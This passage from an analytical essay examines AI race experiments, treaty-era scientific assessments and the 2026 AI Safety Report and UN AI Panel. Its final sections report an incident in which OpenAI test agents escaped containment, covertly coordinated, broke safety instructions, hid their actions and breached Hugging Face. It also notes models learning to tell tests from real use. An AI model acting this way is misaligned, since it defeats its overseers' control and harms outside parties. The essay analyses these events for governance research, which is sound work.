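In the experiments described so far, all players also had equal resources. Hurlstone and colleagues, discussing an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, explain that inequality can make cooperation harder. In that experiment, a computer made three of the six players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. Once players could choose, those who had kept their money still contributed much less than the others. Groups avoided disaster far more often when players could announce what they intended to pay, because the richer players could promise to make up the difference.

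The most important limitation of these games is that players could not gain anything by getting ahead of the others. A player who held back chips saved only a few euros, while a company that cuts its safety testing may capture a market.

### Races with a safety choice

Few experiments combine such a prize with a choice about safety. Economists have long run patent races in the laboratory, in which players decide how much to invest in research, but effort in these races is not dangerous. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that players put in the most effort when they were tied.

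In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied 340 people, recruited online, who completed a race in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

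Players knew that maximum and could see their own accumulated risk on screen. From the second round on, they still chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but the data did not support it. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour.

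The prize helps explain why a high maximum risk deterred so little. In a nine-round race where both players always choose Safe, each gets 59 units. If one plays Unsafe just once, she wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, her chance of a setback is only 10 per cent, and her expected payoff is about 99 units. Her rival has the same temptation, so both may end up taking far more risk than either wanted.

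A rival's behaviour mattered more than the stated risk. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe roughly doubled after the other player had done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was clearly associated with more Unsafe play only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, and only when the analysis also accounted for first-round choices. Both results come from exploratory analyses that the researchers devised after their predictions had failed. In the type of analysis they had planned, the effect of the rival's last move narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

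The experiment is weak evidence against the idea that knowing the danger is enough to make competitors careful. It doesn't test the effect of a shared baseline, because every player had full information in every condition. The setback also hurt only the winner. An experiment closer to the AI case would combine a private prize with a disaster that harms everyone, and would give some players better evidence about the disaster than others.

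### AI models and role-players as stand-ins

Researchers have also had AI models play these games, which is cheaper than recruiting people, but the results are a poor guide to human behaviour. Huynh and colleagues tested five commercial models in the collective-risk game at 11 levels of risk. Four contributed about a fair share at every level above zero, and four of the five still contributed when there was no risk and contributing could only lose them money. Several models could work out which choice paid better at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

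Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the two-player race with seven models. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. The researchers also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Giving it the calculated consequences of each choice did not make it noticeably more cautious. Its share of Unsafe choices went from 52 to 61 per cent, though the margins of error overlap.

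Role-playing exercises are richer than laboratory experiments but much less controlled. In Intelligence Rising, participants play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies as they compete to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions held between 2020 and 2024. Companies in the game typically stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, but players who agreed to slow down still found it hard to trust one another and often deceived each other. These findings are the recollections of three facilitators, and the game was meant partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so they cannot establish how often real companies or governments would do the same.

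## What scientific assessment did for earlier treaties

In the laboratory games, players accepted the facts because the experimenter supplied them. Governments negotiating a treaty have to get their facts from scientists, whom rival governments may distrust. The table compares how scientific assessment worked for four sets of agreements.

| | Ozone | Climate | Biodiversity | Nuclear testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
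| Who wrote the assessment | About 150 scientists, for UN bodies, NASA and other agencies | Several hundred scientists per cycle, for the IPCC | 145 experts, for the 2019 global assessment | Seismologists and officials sent by governments |
| Who could veto its wording | No government | Governments, for the summary | Governments, for the summary | Any participating government |
| How long it took | 13 years from first warning to treaty | Five to eight years between main reports | Three years for the 2019 assessment | 20 years from first meeting to treaty |
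| What states agreed | Halving the main ozone-destroying gases (1987), later a full phase-out | A framework (1992), binding cuts for richer states (1997), national pledges (2015) | A convention (1992), global targets (2022) | A ban on all nuclear explosions (1996), not yet in force |
| Whether the science came first | Yes, but proof of the cause came later | Yes in 1992; since then, influence has run both ways | Not for the convention; yes for the 2022 targets | Yes, by many years |

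### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. Forecasts of the ozone loss shifted over the next decade. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at 16.5 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984.

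In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and further talks but not to any cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. A joint international assessment in 1986 concluded that steady growth in CFC emissions would cause serious ozone losses, but it could not explain the Antarctic hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that delegates deliberately left the hole out of their talks. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before aircraft measurements and a review in March 1988 established that CFCs had caused the hole.

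The negotiators had an agreed account of the risk but no proof of the most alarming damage, so they required a new assessment of the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Governments did not edit these reports. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

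Producers' interests also helped. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American companies feared more national rules that would not bind their European competitors. In 1986 their trade association supported international limits. DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it could have substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. It had shelved much of that research around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. The Protocol also set a common floor, which the assessment alone could not have done, by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. A company that stopped making CFCs therefore did not simply lose its customers to a foreign rival.

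### How the climate panel works

The IPCC, which the UN created in 1988, has a much more elaborate procedure:

1. Governments agree on an outline for each of the three main reports, which cover the physical science, the impacts and the ways to cut emissions.
2. Governments and organisations nominate authors. A Bureau of experts chooses among them for expertise and for a balance of regions, institutions, disciplines and gender, as Bommasani (2025) describes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*.
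3. Experts comment on a first draft, then experts and governments on a second. The authors address every comment, and governments comment once more on the summary (IPCC (2024) guidance sets out these rounds).
4. Governments meet the authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the full report as a whole, without editing it.

*The Politics of Approval*, a chapter based on interviews and observation, describes the last stage. Staff project the text on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the authors rule on whether each change fits the underlying report. Small groups work on the disputed passages, sometimes for days. The meeting decides by consensus, though a country can have its dissent recorded.

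Roughly 100 governments attend the approval meeting, but only about 30 take an active part. In the sixth assessment, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of the recorded interventions. A third of the people who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments were American, German or British. The approval meeting therefore gives developing countries a chance to challenge how scientists from richer countries have framed the problem.

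### What governments do to the wording

Most interventions only swap words or reorder sentences. Some make the text clearer, but others weaken it. During approval of the 2022 summary on cutting emissions, Saudi Arabia tried seven times to add the word "unabated" to passages about reducing emissions. That summary grew from 31 pages to 53. In 2023, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Saudi Arabia also resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and the line was left out.

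The most serious dispute, in 2014, was over how to group countries by income and emissions. Some governments feared that negotiators would use the groupings to assign responsibility under the next climate agreement. After three days without a compromise, delegates deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs. The figures appeared in the journal *Science* instead.

Bommasani says the scientists can veto changes that misstate the consensus. The 2014 dispute shows that this veto does not stop governments from removing true sentences.

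The IPCC (2024) defends the procedure, arguing that the authors' presence keeps changes scientifically sound and that government endorsement gives the report its authority. Endorsement makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later. In 1995 a Saudi delegation objected repeatedly to one sentence but backed down when its country faced being the only one named in a footnote. But endorsement doesn't oblige a government to act. At the 2018 climate talks, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" a report on 1.5°C of warming, although the IPCC's member governments had approved its summary two months earlier.

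### Delay as a veto

Governments can also weaken an assessment by controlling when it appears. The IPCC aims to publish full assessments every five to seven years, and the sixth cycle ran from October 2015 to March 2023. In each of the first six cycles, governments agreed on a timetable within two years, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the current deadlock shows. The seventh cycle began in July 2023 and still has no agreed dates for its three main reports.

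The dispute is about whether all three should appear before governments review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have argued that developing countries need more time to contribute and review. France has called the slower schedule an arbitrary delay. Kari de Pryck, a researcher at the University of Geneva, sees obstruction but also some legitimate concerns about inclusion. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, because a government that wants to stall can use the same arguments as one that lacks staff.

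In October 2026, governments meeting in Addis Ababa failed for the sixth time to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's seventh assessment report, and left the IPCC without a budget for 2027. They agreed on a budget on 4 December, weeks before the money would have run out, but put off the timetable until a meeting in March (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)). President Trump had already ordered the United States out of both the IPCC and the equivalent body for biodiversity in January 2026, as Dialogue Earth's *Trump abandons international climate biodiversity and energy bodies* reports.

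### When the treaty comes first

The IPCC's first report appeared in 1990, two years before the UN climate convention. Since then, negotiators have often set the questions it studies. Small island states campaigned for a limit of 1.5°C because they doubted they would survive 2°C. The 2015 Paris Agreement included 1.5°C as an aspiration, and governments then asked the IPCC to study that limit, which few scientists had done. *The Politics of Approval* describes this as a circuit in which political bargains produce scientific questions and the answers strengthen or alter the bargains.

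Governments signed the biodiversity convention in 1992, two decades before they set up a permanent scientific body on the subject. They largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which was published a few years after the signing. In 2012 they founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), partly to give themselves a stake in the findings. Governments approve its summaries line by line, as they do the IPCC's. Its 2019 global assessment estimated that around a million species faced extinction.

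In December 2022 the convention's members adopted 23 targets for 2030, including the protection of 30 per cent of land and sea. The assessment gave them a common description of the problem, but its effect on the outcome is unclear, because conservationists were already campaigning to protect 30 per cent of the ocean before 2019. Better science has so far improved the targets more than compliance with them. The 2022 targets carry no penalty for failure, and governments had fully met none of the 20 targets they set in 2010.

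### Nuclear testing: agreeing on how to catch a cheat

Seismologists did not have to persuade governments that nuclear weapons were dangerous. Their question was whether anyone could detect a secret test.

Experts first assessed how to police a nuclear test ban too quickly. In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries met in Geneva and agreed in less than eight weeks that a network of about 170 land stations would be enough. New American data soon suggested that small underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. When the United States tried to reopen the findings, Soviet negotiators suspected it of looking for a way out. In 1963 the two sides, unable to agree on the number of inspections, settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests. A shared baseline can damage trust if one side has to revise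 it soon after both have accepted it.

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts on a Swedish proposal. Its government-appointed members worked by consensus on a global system for exchanging seismic data. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake rock slips along a fault. An explosion therefore usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake that sends equally strong waves through the Earth's interior. Stations in many countries can measure and compare both kinds of wave. The group tried out its system in worldwide exercises in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995.

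When negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban began in 1994, diplomats could build on a system that experts from rival states had designed and run together. The resulting network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017.

But although seismology removed one objection to a ban, it did not make governments want one. The group had published its first design in 1978, and the nuclear powers carried out several hundred more tests before they signed the ban in 1996. The Cold War had to end first. By then, the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and was developing ways to maintain its weapons without them. Even so, neither it nor China has ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty cannot enter into force without all three.

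### Do experts change what states want?

The political scientist Peter Haas made the best-known argument that experts can change what governments want. *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) argues that leaders turn to experts when a problem is complicated and they don't know which policy would serve their country. Haas calls a network of these experts an "epistemic community" if they share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards of evidence and a policy aim. If its members advise several governments, those governments hear compatible advice. If members also take posts in ministries, their views can outlast a change of leader.

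Such advice could correct the kind of mistaken belief that turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In Haas's main example, Mediterranean pollution, Algeria at first suspected that controls would hold back its industry, but came to support them after marine scientists gained influence in its government. Haas made a similar argument about ozone protection, where atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials worked together in Washington and at the UN.

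Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta offered a rival explanation in *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994). They expect a state to push for controls if pollution hurts it badly and controls are cheap, and to resist if it suffers little and controls are expensive. On this view, states reach agreement when controls become cheaper, and scientific consensus is secondary.

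The ozone case fits both theories. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an official American estimate that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the benefits to the United States would have been about $1.4 trillion. On these figures, cutting CFCs was worth the cost to the United States whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

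That seems to favour the interest-based explanation, but American officials could not have known their interest without the ozone assessments and the research on skin cancer. Costs fell partly because DuPont resumed work on substitutes when it expected regulation, and it expected regulation partly because of the scientific findings. Assessment and falling costs reinforced each other, and we cannot tell from this case how much either would have achieved alone.

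Climate change is a harder test of Haas's argument. Climate experts are well organised and have advised governments for nearly 40 years, yet global emissions kept rising for decades after the first report. Cutting emissions has been expensive for fossil-fuel producers, and their governments have understood the science well enough to contest it word by word. Experts seem to have much more influence where governments are unsure of their interests than where they know exactly what they would lose.

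### Cautious reports and famous successes

Critics object that consensus reports understate danger. Authors agree most easily on outcomes they can quantify, so they may leave out extreme possibilities. For example, the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise excluded rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the models could not yet represent them. Bommasani points out that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so consensus reports on AI could omit the findings that matter most.

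The usual reply is that a report can describe such risks without claiming to have measured them. The IPCC attaches standard terms for likelihood and confidence to its findings. In its 2021 report, it warned with low confidence that sea level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. Political editing also only partly explains why assessments understate risks. No government edited the American ozone forecasts, yet the lowest forecast of ozone loss appeared a year before scientists reported the Antarctic hole.

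Famous successes are also a biased sample. Writers often discuss the Montreal Protocol because it worked, while cases in which good science led to no treaty get less attention. Radoslav Dimitrov compared both kinds in *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation* (2003). Scientists knew a good deal about the extent and causes of deforestation, but governments did not agree on a binding forest treaty. Dimitrov attributes this to a lack of reliable evidence that deforestation causes harm across borders. Governments had such evidence for ozone depletion. If he is right, an AI assessment would do more for cooperation by showing how one country's AI system could harm another country than by listing risks in general.

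### How writers on AI use the cases

Besides the IPCC, Ho and colleagues take IPBES and the ozone panel as models for their proposed commission. Because existing research is thin, they suggest that the commission should also organise conferences, publish research agendas and, like IPBES, begin with a common conceptual framework. They consider line-by-line approval an option if legitimacy is the main concern. But they worry that governments would nominate the experts, and that there is no established discipline, comparable to climate science, to help them resist political pressure. They conclude that a commission with broad political representation may fail to build a consensus, and that smaller, less formal panels may respond faster.

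Bommasani looks for a solution outside government. Bommasani argues that the Safety Report already gathers the evidence well, but that no body helps AI researchers agree on what it means for policy. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, could do this through a standing working group, a special track for papers, debates, and surveys. Possible subjects include which tests of AI systems count as state of the art and which measures should decide whether a rule applies to a developer.

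These questions are narrow enough for researchers to make progress on them. But the conference depends heavily on industry money, a problem Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage. The conference also gives governments no formal role. The IPCC has authority partly because governments approve its findings, and even a sound statement by researchers would lack that advantage.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts. Participants liked the idea of a body that would combine independently built risk models, as the IPCC does. But they warned that the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. An AI panel would face similar pressure, because frontier developers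 have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their own systems. Jackson and colleagues see no easy way to protect a panel from this pressure while keeping the legitimacy that broad participation brings.

The ozone panels came closest to doing both. Scientists controlled the wording, governments met separately to decide how to respond, and the treaty required governments to review the science again within four years. Governments may have accepted this arrangement only because the costs were low and the main producers had dropped their opposition. Where more is at stake, they may insist on a say in the wording.

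### Where AI differs

AI changes much faster than the atmosphere. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. An AI assessment on the IPCC's schedule would describe systems that developers had already replaced several times. Even the ozone panels' four-year interval would be too long, but a treaty that its members can tighten as evidence arrives would suit AI well.

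Evidence about AI is also more secret, and most of it belongs to private companies. A small British team discovered the ozone hole with ground instruments and needed no one's permission. Seismic waves cross borders without the consent of the state that caused them. Chemical companies held private knowledge about substitutes, and the ozone treaty's technical panels brought in industry engineers to obtain it, but scientists could measure the damage independently. Frontier developers control access to their unreleased systems, their internal test results and many records of what went wrong. A panel that relies on published research will miss much of this, but if it relies on the developers for the rest, it has to trust the companies it is assessing.

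Military value makes disclosure even harder. Few governments saw CFCs as a source of national power, as they did nuclear weapons. The seismologists could cooperate despite this because they studied how to detect an explosion without asking how anyone had built the bomb. Scientists assessing AI cannot separate such questions as easily because, as in Ding's model, a warning about a dangerous capability can also reveal who is ahead.

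## How the existing assessments of AI are made and what they found

Two international assessments of AI now appear regularly: the Safety Report and the reports of the UN Panel. Independent experts write both, and governments cannot edit either. Both come out much faster than the climate reports because AI systems change within months.

### How experts write the Safety Report

The British government commissioned the Safety Report at the Bletchley summit. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that the first version was narrow. It covered only the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) and used only published sources. The British government decided the procedure alone and gave the chair full editorial control. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January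 2025.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. More than 100 experts contributed, though a team of a little over 30 wrote the text. The work had three stages:

1. Outside specialists commented on early drafts.
2. The writers combined the drafts and sent them to three groups: an Expert Advisory Panel, a set of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.
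3. The writers decided which comments to accept. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, had the final responsibility.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio and colleagues write in the abstract that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member. Australia chose a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The nominees gave technical feedback but had no veto.

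China, India and Saudi Arabia are on the list of nominating countries, but the United States, which has the most frontier developers under its jurisdiction, is not. American researchers still helped write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts.

Britain still commissions the report, according to the research institute IISD. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The team issued two interim updates in late 2025, according to the website Dear Hueman (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November paper, still cites the February edition. That edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was almost a year old by November.

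### What the 2026 edition found

The assessment found that capabilities were rising quickly but unevenly. AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The best systems earned gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

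The evidence was much stronger for some risks than for others. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. For biological weapons, the evidence was mostly that the risk could not be ruled out. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. The assessment concluded that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

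Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most efforts to manage risk remained voluntary. Models had become better at telling tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. The writers warned that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk, which is the pressure behind a race to the bottom.

Bengio and colleagues respond to the evidence dilemma by concentrating on the questions about which least is known. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, partly so that the report would complement the UN Panel's work. They use four OECD scenarios for the years to 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress than today's.

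### How the UN Panel works

The UN Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Two are from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. Besides their yearly report to the Global Dialogue, they can issue shorter thematic briefs when they think it necessary.

The Panel's work has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Members can report what the evidence shows and which measures exist, but should not tell governments which to adopt. The General Assembly also restricted the Panel to non-military uses of AI, so it cannot cover the uses that rival states have most reason to hide from one another.

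The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in the three months after its first meeting in March. Members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. They released the report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The UN Panel plans its first comprehensive report for the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

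### What the preliminary report found

The members' central finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The top score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share.

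The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the figure in a yearly report would be too low by a factor of three to eight by the time the next one appeared. The Panel uses thematic briefs to fill the gap between reports.

The report also includes figures on who is ahead. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 per cent. In the mathematical models, new information about who is ahead can make a race more dangerous, but these figures come from published research that rival governments could already read. The Panel's chart of test results shows only the best score in the world at each date, without naming the developer.

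The Panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' voluntary commitments. They are fragmented, companies run most of them, and few include any check on whether they work. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs. This is a serious gap because a government asked to impose a common minimum standard will want to know which practices reduce the risk, and the Panel cannot yet identify them.

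Members list this among the areas where they cannot draw confident conclusions. They give the list as a set of examples:

- whether time saved on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive
- how AI will affect employment
- how far AI could help non-state groups use chemical or biological weapons
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its full life cycle
- what effects the global supply chain for AI has
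- whether governance instruments work in practice
- how people's individual dealings with AI add up to effects on society

The evidence on employment is mixed, which helps explain why the members were cautious. One study found that jobs for American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent relative to others. Danish data, however, showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The members report both results and suggest that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

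The preliminary report is less careful about the race to the bottom. Its summary of security risks states that rapid international action on shared standards could reduce risk by avoiding a race between companies and between countries. The key points below that statement cover cyberattacks, synthetic media, environmental damage and the difficulty of verifying AI systems, but none documents a race. A single citation supports the related claim that international coordination could mitigate global risks. The claim about a race may well be right, but the report is weak evidence for it.

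### What "broad consensus" means

The members describe the report as "a broad consensus" and say that none of them has to endorse every point. They call their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning that it was not unanimous. The report contains no vote counts or dissents, so readers cannot tell whether 39 members support a particular sentence or only 25.

Consensus is stricter at the IPCC, where governments agree on every line of the summary, than at the UN Panel, whose members agreed on a report as a whole and only as individuals. According to Pouget and colleagues, the interim version of the Safety Report included a short dissent from the Irish representative, who found the report's tone "excessively negative".

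Scientists from the United States, China and Russia all put their names to the UN Panel's report, which makes it harder for any of those governments to dismiss it as a rival's propaganda. But the scientists may still disagree about disputed questions, such as how likely people are to lose control of AI agents, and their support does not commit any government. The Panel offers the report as "a common scientific starting point", and governments have to decide separately whether to use it as one.

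### The two bodies compared

| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution 79/325, from 2025 |
| Authors | More than 30 writers under one chair, with over 100 contributors in all | 40 members with two co-chairs |
| Government role | 29 countries nominate advisers, who comment on drafts but have no veto | The General Assembly appoints the members; the UN does not review or approve findings |
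| Frequency | A full edition about once a year, with shorter updates | A yearly report, with thematic briefs as needed |
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |

The Safety Report and the UN Panel both find that capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards, that tests before release are becoming less reliable, and that governments face an evidence dilemma. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the two are not independent. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. At least three other Panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran, also contributed to the Safety Report. The Panel's preliminary report cites the Safety Report as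 its source for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill.

The field is small, so any two panels would probably share some members. This overlap doesn't make the findings wrong, but a government that distrusts one assessment has little reason to treat the other as a second opinion.

### An assessment in ten weeks

The UN Panel's first thematic brief shows how quickly experts can assess a new event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, says the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI did not notice it for days.

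Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found and contained the intrusion, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Scientific American reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a small set of internal data, and that Hugging Face had found no sign of changes to its public models. At the time, the company was still checking whether the attack had affected its customers' data.

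The first accounts of the attack left out much important information. The OECD's entry, whose summary is machine-written, describes a single agent. On 18 August, five weeks after the attack ended, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that several agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack.

The UN Panel published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack ended. World leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly, and two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI. The Panel released an "advance unedited version" to meet that date.

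In the UN Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the statement accompanying the brief, Bengio explains that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, meaning one its developers did not intend; the capability to pursue it; and an environment that allows it. In this incident, all three came together outside a laboratory.

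The immediate lesson the members drew was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. The more serious lesson was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If so, stronger safeguards might not be enough, because a capable agent could understand them and plan around them. The members concluded that stopping this attack did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents.

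They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also did not treat their uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. This is a sensible way for a panel to handle the evidence dilemma when it has to report on a danger nobody can measure, because it separates what happened from what might follow without understating the gap between them.

News coverage dropped some of the caution. The Panel had written that the traditional model of safeguarding was unravelling, but Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report, turned this into a claim about "current firewalls". The article also dated the attack to between May and July, so accounts differ on when it happened.

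The two assessments also define "loss of control" differently, and a common baseline would need a single definition. The UN Panel defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The incident in which agents ran unchecked for three days arguably meets this definition. It does not meet the Safety Report's, because Hugging Face contained the agents. A diplomat who read in February that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, and in September that the conditions for one had come together, might overestimate how much the science had changed.

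In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the Panel's whole approach. They argue that the Panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects corporate liability, an established remedy. They also question why the Panel chose this incident first and how openly it works.

Their first objection is partly unfair, since the Panel does mention neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But the Panel considers the other lesson more serious, and that emphasis affects what governments do next. If the main cause was carelessness, liability and ordinary security rules would do much to prevent similar incidents. If it was the way developers train agents, a careful company could have the same problem, and governments would have more reason to slow development until researchers understand it.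 We can't tell from one incident which cause matters more, particularly when most of the records belong to OpenAI.

### The proposal for two assessments

Two years earlier, Pouget and colleagues had argued that no single body could do everything an AI assessment requires. Their paper was based on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University held in July 2024. Including every country wins political support but slows the work. Covering many topics keeps more governments interested but makes the report less coherent. Relying on peer-reviewed research keeps the report rigorous but leaves out the newest information, which companies hold.

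They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, which governments would help to shape, as they do at the IPCC. The process would be slow, but governments would be more likely to accept the result. A separate group of independent scientists would report at least once a year on risks from advanced AI. Governments might approve the group's list of questions but would have no say over the answers. The two bodies would share advisers and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other.

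The two assessments divide the subjects much as Pouget and colleagues had proposed. The Safety Report concentrates on frontier risks, appears about once a year and uses scenarios, which Pouget and colleagues thought governments would politicise if they helped to write them. The UN Panel covers a wider range of subjects, including health, education, jobs and human rights. The two share experts, and the UN nominates a member of the Safety Report's advisory panel.

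The division of political roles did not come about. Governments have no part in writing the UN Panel's reports, and the Panel finished its first one in three months rather than several years. Governments have more access to the text of the Safety Report, because their nominees comment on drafts. Pouget and colleagues had warned against this kind of UN body, fearing that a purely scientific process under the UN might dilute the content on risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving member states.

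The closest precedent they discuss is the UN committee on atomic radiation, but they thought its model, in which scientists write reports that governments review but do not approve, would suit AI less well. Their reasons were that radiation science is fairly stable and that the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards. The UN Panel, by contrast, works on a fast-moving subject and covers economic benefits at length.

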